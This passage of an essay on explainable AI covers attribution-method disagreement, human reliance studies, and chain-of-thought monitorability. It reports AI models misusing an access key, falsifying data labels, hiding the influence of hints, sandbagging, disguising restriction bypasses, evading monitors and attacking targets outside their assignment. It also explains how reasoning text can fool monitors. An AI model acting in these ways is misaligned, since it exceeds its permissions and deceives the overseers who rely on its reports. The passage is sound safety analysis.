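Explanation methods can disagree even when none of them has made a mistake. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to a patient's risk score for every unit of lactate, and her lactate is 2, which is also the average. A gradient gives lactate a score of 0.1, the effect of one more unit. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 0.2, lactate's whole contribution to the risk score. SHAP gives 0, because her lactate is average. Each number is accurate, but a screen that labels all of them "importance" will confuse anyone who compares them. Such differences in what the methods measure probably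 explain part of Krishna and colleagues' results. On defendants' records, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and disagreed strongly with the two methods that multiply by something like the input.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 practitioners and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP 66.7% of the time it was on offer, and gradient-times-input 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third or so were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is worrying because people then discard the explanations most likely to reveal an unreasonable model. The paper's widely quoted figure, that 86% of responses showed no principled way of resolving disagreements, is less reliable than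 it sounds because it comes from only 14 people describing their daily work.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods give more similar explanations of their predictions. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. A hospital would do better to decide which question its clinicians need answered and choose a method suited to it.

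### Proofs that some scores cannot answer some questions

The most popular scores may be no better than guessing for telling a user how the output would change if one feature of the input changed a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines this common type of question, which a clinician asks when she wonders whether a slightly lower breathing volume would make the model less confident that her patient is ready.

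Their main theorem covers every method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over some baseline. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

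This difficulty arises even when a model has only one feature. Suppose two models use only breathing volume, and both give 0.80 for this patient and 0.50 on average. Completeness then requires a score of +0.30 for breathing volume in both. But near this patient's value, the first model's output may rise with breathing volume while the second's falls. The score compares her with the average patient, so it doesn't show how a small change in her breathing volume would change the output.

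Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any pair of behaviours a user wants to tell apart. Let *sensitivity* be the probability that a test based on the scores detects a behaviour when it is present, and *specificity* the probability that it gives a negative result when the behaviour is absent, each taken for the model on which the test does worst. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

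Tossing a coin instead of using the scores would achieve 0.5 for both, and no use of the scores can beat that trade-off. The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to behave this way, such as ordinary neural networks. It does not apply if the model is known to be linear.

A worst-case guarantee may not describe the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and took 20 test examples for each network. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing on both questions. On simple tables, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method performed about as well as guessing.

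These results mean that a positive SHAP score is no reason to expect a higher reading to produce a higher output, and that a score of zero does not prove the model ignores a feature. SHAP can still be right about what it measures, which is how a prediction came to differ from the average.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. To establish the right answers in their experiments, they made 20 copies of each input, changed one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. A hospital could show a clinician the resulting curve for breathing volume. This would answer her question about the model without any theory of how to divide credit for a prediction among features. The method needs a lot of computation only when she wants to vary many features together.

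When features carry overlapping information, as Jia and colleagues' three measures of blood pressure do, equally accurate models of the same data can rely mainly on different features. A newer proof, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), shows that no ranking of features can then be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means ranking every pair. If a hospital replaces one such model with another that puts systolic and mean pressure in the opposite order, a ranking faithful to each model must change. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the pair unranked. A clinician could therefore see a different explanation for the same patient after a routine update, even though the prediction and the model's accuracy haven't changed.

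### Greater trust and better-placed trust

An explanation helps the person acting on a prediction if it helps her accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. Many studies instead measure whether explanations increase trust. Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 yes-or-no predictions, of which 80 are correct, and that a clinician who rejects a prediction acts on the opposite answer.

| | Correct predictions accepted (of 80) | Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
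|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Explanation that makes everything more convincing | 72 | 16 | 76 |
| Explanation that makes errors easier to see | 72 | 4 | 88 |

The merely convincing explanation raises her accuracy from 74% to 76%, but she now accepts most of the wrong predictions, and she would get 80% by accepting every prediction without thinking. An experimenter might still report the increase as a success. When a model is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often tends to raise their accuracy, so a good experimenter also reports what happens when the model is wrong.

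In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose models about as accurate as the participants, so that each had room to correct the other. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw explanations, including some written by human experts. People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but explanations did not add to that improvement. They made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct.

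Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Each saw up to nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. Two cases had no model prediction, to provide a baseline. Six had predictions, three from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also get explanations that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray, while the other 231 got no explanations.

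| Model's predictions | Explanation | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 points |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 points |
| Biased | No | −11.3 points |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 points |

Regulators had suggested that explanations could help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. In this study, explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the result does not rule out a useful benefit. Clinicians may also be less careful when answering a survey than with real patients. Even so, a hospital has no good reason to rely on highlighted X-rays to protect against a biased model.

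Explanations can increase people's trust in a model without improving the accuracy of their decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) gave dermatologists explanations in terms they already use, such as the features of a mole that suggest cancer. Compared with the same model's predictions alone, the explanations increased the dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses, but did not significantly improve their diagnostic accuracy.

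*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses occurred mainly in tasks that required decisions. Providing an explanation with the AI's output made no significant difference. The experiments varied widely in their tasks and types of explanation, so some types may work well even though the average shows no significant effect. Still, the result suggests that adding an explanation does not reliably improve decisions.

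In 2025, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues reported a similar pattern for language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, explanations supporting the model's answers made participants rely more on those answers, whether they were correct or incorrect.

### The argument for validation instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current methods are unlikely to help anyone decide about an individual patient, and that regulators shouldn't require explanations for clinical models. A heatmap, for instance, may show that part of a lung mattered to the prediction without showing what the model detected there. The clinician is likely to assume that the model found whatever she would have looked for. If the heatmap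 looks odd, she can't tell whether the model is wrong or only the explanation is.

They would put the effort into validating the model by testing it thoroughly on many patients, including patients from other hospitals. They still think explanations are useful to developers and auditors, who can study many cases and test anything suspicious further. They object to treating a prediction's explanation as assurance about that prediction at the bedside.

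Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that doctors already use laboratory results without knowing exactly how each test works. Doctors do know how often the test is wrong, and regulation makes it reliable. Sendak and colleagues built Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University's hospital that estimates every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They made no deliberate effort to explain its predictions.

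The team sought clinicians' trust in other ways. They trained the model on the hospital's own records, compared it with the scores that doctors already used, and presented its successes and failures at staff meetings. Four clinicians who had helped design the model tried it during a three-month period before launch. The team also registered a clinical trial in advance, discussed turning the system off if it brought no improvement, and set up an outside board to monitor safety. They used a one-page sheet called "Model Facts", inspired by drug labels, to tell staff how the model had performed, where they should not use it, and that it gave no reasons for high scores.

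The team also designed the work around the model's errors. A nurse called the emergency doctor about each patient with a high score, and only the doctor could diagnose sepsis. At the cut-off for a high score, only 20% of the model's warnings were correct, so someone had to check each one. Nurses soon began reading the patient's record before calling, to prepare for the doctor's questions. Sendak and colleagues concluded that the clinical decision needed an explanation but the model's output did not. The nurses put together the reasons for the decision from the patient's record.

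This is good evidence that a hospital can introduce an unexplained model into routine care, but it doesn't show that patients did better, because the trial had not yet reported and the people describing the project had built the system. They also observed that clinicians may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted with experience. The clinicians Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed expected to learn the same way, by developing "a sense of when it's working and when it's limited". Learning this takes longer when errors are rare or are discovered only weeks later.

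Validation measures error rates across a group, a limit that explanations are meant to overcome. A doctor who knows that one sepsis warning in five is correct knows that she should check, but not which patients have it. A confidence score for each prediction could give her more information, and the clinicians in Tonekaboni and colleagues' study also wanted one. Developers can test such scores by checking whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, but heatmaps have no equally simple test. For the types of explanation in the experiments above, Ghassemi and colleagues seem to be right that validation should be the main evidence for trusting a model.

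### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

Their argument is weaker against explanations that let a person verify the answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people have little reason to check, and many will accept the answer without checking.

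In five experiments, 731 participants had to find the way out of mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Finding a route through a large maze takes a long time, but checking whether a drawn route goes through a wall is quick. When the maze was hard and the explanation easy to check, explanations reduced how often people accepted wrong answers. They made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve without help. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when they stood to gain more money from being right. People may therefore ignore explanations partly because using them takes more work than it seems to be worth, and hospitals could change how much work is required.

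*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation helps people do better than either they or the AI would alone only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Most explanations don't let them do this. A clinician who knows that alertness added 0.30 to the output still has to assess the patient to find out whether she can breathe unaided. The argument accounts well for the results of Bansal and colleagues, whose participants still had to read the review or work through the logic question to find out whether the model was right.

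Few medical predictions come with an explanation that lets a clinician verify them on the spot, since no one can yet observe, for example, whether a patient will manage without a ventilator. But she can sometimes check parts of a prediction quickly. Wachter and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals can direct people to the data worth checking for mistakes. If a slightly different breathing volume would change the output, the clinician can check the sensor in seconds. In the retinal system that Ward and Habli describe, she can compare the map of tissues with the scan. These checks verify only an input or an intermediate step, so the final prediction can still be wrong.

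The experiment by Kim and colleagues fits this account. Participants relied less on a language model's incorrect answers when the model provided sources they could open and read, or when its explanation contradicted itself. Someone who wants explanations to protect users could start by measuring how long users take to discover a wrong answer with and without the explanation. If the explanation saves no time, users will probably ignore it or take it as a reason to agree.

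## Can a language model's written reasoning explain what it does in operation?

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study read explanations that a language model wrote for them. Many current models also write a *chain of thought*, in which they work through a task before they answer or act. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated case in which a user asked Astra, a model released that September, to investigate duplicate notifications. The model took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation explicitly allowed this. A reviewer who wanted to know why would naturally start with the text the model wrote just before it took the key.

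The reasoning a model writes before acting looks like a ready-made specific explanation, since it is in plain language and concerns one task. It can also affect the action, because the model takes in its earlier text as it continues.

A reviewer could instead ask the model afterwards why it took the key. The model's answer would be a *rationale*, written too late to have influenced the action. Engineers could also measure the model's internal activity while it worked, using tools like the features and attribution graphs that researchers study before release. A measurement doesn't depend on how the model describes itself, but people still have to interpret it.

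The rationales a model gives after it acts seem to be the least informative kind of written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes an experiment in which models were asked follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". A second model, acting as a monitor, detected more misbehavior when it could read the reasoning the first model wrote before replying. Reading only the reply helped less. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw something similar in the model Astra, which falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld corrections.

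Users often can't read the full chain of thought. Guan, Wang and colleagues had to leave the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and the Claude 4 models out of *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's experiment, because those models' developers shared only summaries of the reasoning. A summary can lose information from the original, so the user may have a poorer explanation than the developer.

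### Planting a hint

Researchers test a chain of thought by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the text mentions it, because nobody can read the model's computation to compare the two directly. They ask a multiple-choice question many times, then repeat this with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model chooses D more often with the hint, the hint has influenced it. The researchers then check whether the reasoning for those answers mentions the hint.

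Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach for language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), text suggesting a particular answer significantly shifted the models' outputs in that study, but their reasoning did not mention the text.

Those models wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that such text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. Developers train newer *reasoning models* with reinforcement learning, which rewards good final answers and mostly does not score the chain of thought. That gave some reason to hope that the chain of thought would show more accurately how these models reach their answers.

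Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested two reasoning models and found that their written reasoning usually left out the hints they had used. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers without mentioning the hint.

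Deciding which answers a hint caused is harder than it sounds. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses at random among four options, so it chooses D 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise. It then chooses D in

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85

of its runs. The hint really caused 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of those D answers. But researchers see only the rise from 0.25 to 0.85, which lets them attribute at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, to the hint. They can't tell which of the D answers these are. The experiment therefore shows how often a chain of thought omits an influence, but usually not whether it omitted one in a particular run. The exception is when the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, because then every such answer must be due to it.

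In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might lead a model to look for arguments for answer D, and the arguments it writes down might then lead it to choose D. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

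The objection is a good reason not to use the hint test as the only measure of faithfulness, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to act on the answer. If a model proposes a diagnosis because the patient suggested it, a doctor needs to know that, even if the model's written argument also contributed to its answer.

OpenAI runs nearly the same test on its current models. The model has to diagnose a patient from case data, and in some runs the prompt also includes the patient's opinion, which the researchers have set to the correct diagnosis. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's chain of thought contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale", which made the influence hard to detect. Astra's final answers did acknowledge the patient's opinion more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI scores this test differently from Chen and colleagues,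 so the results do not show whether models leave out such influences more or less often than in 2025.

### Why incomplete reasoning can still be useful

Catching misbehaviour does not require a complete account of the model's computation. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The text is not fully faithful, but anyone who knows their times tables can follow it. The paper focuses instead on *monitorability*, which is how accurately a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the text, since a faithful chain of thought in French is no use to a monitor that can't process French.

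Korbak and colleagues expect a model's written reasoning to contain useful information partly because models tend to write down what they are doing even when they don't need to. For example, models that exploit flaws in their tasks have written things like "Let's hack". This tendency helps monitors, but training could weaken it.

The other is *necessity*, which comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer computes each word fragment through a fixed number of layers that run in one direction. The result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes a fragment and takes it as new input. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's memory for intermediate results.

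This means some of the information a model uses on a hard task must be in its chain of thought. But people may not be able to understand all of what is written there, and it may not include the part they are looking for. A model could write down the harmless steps of a plan and work out the harmful ones internally. Some harmful actions also need very little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore write that monitoring does not "by itself produce strong evidence of safety" when a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning.

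Guan and colleagues' results fit this account. In one set of tasks, a tool failed or essential information was missing, and the model only had to claim falsely that it had done the work, which takes no planning. The researchers found chains of thought that gave no sign of the lie. In their other tests of misbehaviour, nearly all the misses they examined seemed to come from labelling mistakes.

Developers can also use partial reasoning to spot tests that may not reflect real use. Exame reports a November 2026 study in which OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes it examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. These figures exclude any suspicions the models didn't write down.

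### Measuring monitorability

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate written reasoning for *legibility* (whether a person can follow it) and *coverage* (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. But a clear and complete argument may still not be the one that produced the output, as with the false justifications that Chen and colleagues found. Emmons and colleagues present their scores as a measure of normal behaviour and recommend separate tests for models that try to avoid detection.

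Guan and colleagues test monitors against known facts about what the model did. Their December 2025 suite has 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, of three types:

| Type | Example | Question for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A medical case with the patient's own opinion added | Did the opinion influence the diagnosis? |
| Process | A physics problem with three known routes to the answer | Does the reasoning follow one of the routes? |
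| Outcome-property | A coding task that no honest solution can complete | Did the model cheat to pass the tests? |

They summarise a monitor's performance as

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

G-mean² is the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by its specificity, so a monitor that flags tasks at random half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Accuracy would be a poor substitute. If a model cheats in five tasks out of 100, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate, but its g-mean² is zero.

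Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody knows exactly which answers the hint caused. In the four-option example, a monitor gets the full detection score if it flags at least 71% of the D answers. If it flags 60%, it scores 0.60/0.71, or about 0.85. The researchers also tell the monitor that the model received the hint in every run, including those without one, so the monitor can't score well just by noticing which prompts contained hints.

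Monitors given only the chain of thought did much better than monitors given only actions and final answers, and monitors given everything generally did best. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. A developer could therefore sometimes replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, which would be easier to monitor and nearly as capable but would need more computation. Results varied across tasks, and monitorability was very low on one that tests whether a model sides with users who ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute.

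To test whether their evaluation suite could detect a loss of monitorability, the researchers trained models to write less informative reasoning. The suite clearly detected a general loss. When they trained a model to avoid only three topics, scores fell on just one of the 13 evaluations, so a smaller suite could easily miss a narrow loss.

Scores can also fall because the model has stopped doing what the monitor is meant to detect. During one training run, monitorability seemed to drop on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was being penalized for failing to detect sandbagging that wasn't there. They now use some of the runs to select questions on which the hint has a clear effect, and the remaining runs to score the monitor. After this correction, there were too few valid questions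 to report results from later in the training run.

### The decline in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* still presented this weakness as reassuring, because models that can't control what they write in their reasoning are less likely to be able to use it to mislead a monitor. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had used the corrected method, so the earlier mistake with sandbagging is unlikely to explain the decline.

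Monitors that read Astra's chain of thought did worse than before for most text lengths, as did monitors given everything. Monitors given only actions and final answers did better. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty chains of thought more often.

In several tests, the gap largely disappeared when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length. The difference in length therefore helps to explain the decline, but comparing equal lengths can understate what a monitor loses in practice. A monitor can only use what the model writes, and at the medium reasoning setting Astra wrote much less than its predecessor. In two tests, including the one with patients' opinions, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote as much. Its wording was also sometimes less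 clear. When it got around a restriction in a coding task, it often described this as ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing the restriction.

OpenAI also measures *controllability*, which is how often a model follows instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. Longer texts are harder to control, so the fairest comparison is between chains of thought of similar length. For those of 750 to 1,250 word fragments, the results were:

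| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, the researchers asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug in its chain of thought, and still gave the right answer. It could do this because recalling a name doesn't require written steps. A reader can't learn from that chain of thought how the model reached the answer.

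*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found, across 12 models, that the relationship between controllability and monitorability depended on the type of instruction and the type of test, so high controllability doesn't always mean low monitorability. OpenAI's direct results on monitorability are therefore better evidence that it declined than the rise in controllability from 16.1% to 60.9%. Astra sometimes avoided detection when testers instructed it to, although OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task required.

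The argument from necessity is weakening, however, because fewer tasks now require written reasoning. Astra can do far more than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from writing a chain of thought. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that it may be able to manage tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could under this restriction, measured by how long a person would take.

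OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) finds that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can do more without writing out their reasoning, as can models with certain design changes. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in two large training runs, but warned that this might change at a larger scale. OpenAI now expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

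The design of the network may matter more in future. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can carry out more steps before writing anything. The experts it interviewed worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read the models' reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that design changes did not cause the rise in Astra's controllability.

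A model with an unusual design is not necessarily much harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied tests released by OpenAI to DiffusionGemma, which refines whole blocks of text instead of writing one fragment at a time. DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma, a conventional model. The paper notes that this may be partly because DiffusionGemma still wrote its blocks in sequence, so each block could serve as memory for the next.

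Evidence from outside OpenAI also suggests a decline in monitorability. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in its pre-release tests. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), a safety case based on this kind of monitoring would require models to keep writing reasoning that monitors can use, and developers to show that models could not cause a catastrophe without such reasoning. Astra's results make it harder to argue that either condition is met.

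OpenAI released Astra because its other tests suggested that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. The company relies mainly on training models to behave as intended and treats monitoring as an additional layer. It accepts that it needs other ways to audit models besides reading their chains of thought. But the decline also affects some of the evidence for good behaviour. OpenAI checks the chain of thought for signs that a model behaved well only because it suspected a test, and it will miss more such cases if models write less.

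### When the reasoning persuades the monitor

A monitor can rely too much on a model's written reasoning. Exame describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and failed to flag 19% of those containing a violation. When AISI added the full chain of thought to the records, the monitor missed 51%.

The difference may have arisen because the reasoning made the violations look justified. People in Kim and colleagues' experiment were similarly more willing to accept wrong answers that came with supporting explanations. Exame reports that OpenAI's published account includes neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference, so this explanation is a guess. AISI also raises the possibility that models from the same family have similar blind spots. It could not avoid this risk by using another company's model, because OpenAI had temporarily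 asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models.

The result conflicts with the pattern in OpenAI's tests, where monitors with access to the reasoning usually did better than monitors with access only to actions. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to bad behavior. An action such as deleting a database may look suspicious whatever the model writes about it. Poor performance on a test is much more ambiguous because the failure may be genuine, so a monitor has to depend more on the text. Guan and colleagues suggest combining monitors that have access to different information. An operator could run one monitor on the actions alone and another on the full record, then investigate whenever either raises an alarm. This would prevent a persuasive chain of thought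 from cancelling an alarm about the action itself, but it would also produce more false alarms.

### Alarms and explanations

Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity while it works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that begins with activation probes, which detect particular patterns in that activity. Reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use. Other AI agents can reconstruct the sequence of actions from the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene.

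The simplest monitors of a model's activations are linear probes, like those that Smith and colleagues compared with sparse autoencoders. They are fitted to labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. A probe raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold, even if the model has written nothing or its chain of thought looks harmless. This makes probes more useful as chains of thought get shorter.

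In September 2026, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The combined monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today does not report which layer detected the problem, so the case is evidence that the monitors together can catch a problem quickly, but not that probes in particular can.

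An alarm may also be false, especially when the behaviour is rare. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or about 0.06%. Suppose 60 of 100,000 tasks involve real misbehaviour, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Its g-mean² would be high, at 0.89, but it would produce 54 true alarms and about 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 20 would be real. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that appear to be part of a broader misaligned plan, and every alert at this level so far has been either a mistake or part of an artificial test.

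Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause of the behavior. If a probe had gone off when Astra took the access key, the score would show that the model's activity resembled earlier examples of misuse. Astra might have interpreted the request to fix notifications as permission to use the key, followed a malicious instruction in a file it read, or treated the situation as a test in which nothing was real. An operator can pause the agent without knowing the cause, but each cause would need a different remedy.

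A model's chain of thought may suggest why it acted as it did, but can't prove it, because the model can write down reasons that didn't affect its action and leave out hints that affected its answer. OpenAI uses a monitor to judge whether a model behaved well because it knew that someone might be checking, and calls the monitor's judgement "necessarily not causal" because it relies on interpreting the text. AISI had the same difficulty when it gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks. The model often wrote that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, but AISI could not tell how far the thought had influenced the attacks.

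Investigators can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the task again, as researchers do with hints. AISI did this with Astra's instructions. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. By Guan and colleagues' reasoning, at least 97% of the attacks in the first group depended on the instruction being missing, assuming that the explicit wording never provoked an attack. An investigator could therefore be fairly confident that any given attack in that group would not have happened with clearer instructions. This explains a specific attack better than an alarm or a chain of thought alone could, but it does not explain why Astra attacked in 12% of the runs and not in the rest.

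## Does confidence in the model carry over to one decision, or the reverse?

An investigator who has explained one of Astra's attacks still doesn't know how often the model would attack during other tasks. An auditor who reads explanations of a few hundred individual predictions has the same difficulty drawing a conclusion about the whole predictive model. A clinician has to reason in the other direction, from a regulator's approval of a model to its prediction for one patient. Both inferences can be reasonable, but they depend on different assumptions.

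### From the model to one prediction

Invented numbers show how much an overall accuracy can hide. Suppose that a weaning model is right for 95% of patients, but only for 50% of those with a rare lung condition, who make up 2% of the total. Its accuracy for everyone else is then

(0.95 − 0.02 × 0.50) / 0.98 = 0.959

or about 95.9%. Leaving out the patients with the condition would raise the overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a regulator who saw only the average would have little reason to suspect a problem.

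If a clinician knows nothing else about a patient, 95% is a fair estimate of the chance that the model is right about him. Once she learns that he has the condition, her estimate should fall to 50%, although neither the model nor its approval has changed.

Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. McDermid and colleagues tested their networks on 231 admissions, which would include only four or five patients from such a small group. With five patients, a model that is right half the time for this group would still get at least four right in 19% of tests. Developers can collect data on more patients with the condition, but only if they suspect that it matters.

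Similarly, a surrogate may match the model for most patients but not for this one. The clinician can partly check this by running both on the patient's record. If their outputs differ, the surrogate does not explain this prediction. Even if they match, the surrogate may have used different features to reach the same output.

An average measure of faithfulness can also hide bad explanations. Suppose every explanation from one method is wrong about the model's output for 5% of similar patients. With another method, 90% of explanations are perfect, but the other 10% are each wrong for half of similar patients. Both methods have an average error of 5%. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) avoids this problem by measuring the share of explanations whose error exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 20%, the first method would score 0% and the second 10%. A hospital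 would learn how common bad explanations are, though not which patients get them.

A feature that ranks low in importance overall can still strongly influence the prediction for one patient. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, studied a model that predicted deaths among 14,407 Americans from 79 features. Some medical tests had little importance overall but greatly influenced the predictions for the few people with abnormal results. Influence also varied among people with the same reading. For example, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones.

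### From a sample of predictions to the model

Suppose that an auditor picks 300 predictions at random, gets an explanation for each, and finds no bad reason, such as a hospital's tag. Assume for now that she would recognise every bad reason in the sample. If a share *p* of all the model's predictions had bad reasons, the probability of a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find an upper limit for *p*, she asks when that probability would be only 5%:

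(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

300 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/300 = 1%

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the true rate were above 1%, a clean sample would occur less than one time in 20. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the same rule, 3/*n* for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). A limit of 1% still allows up to 100 bad reasons in every 10,000 predictions.

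Now suppose that the explanation method reveals only half of the bad reasons. Each sampled prediction then exposes one with probability *p*/2, so the equation becomes

(1 − *p*/2)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

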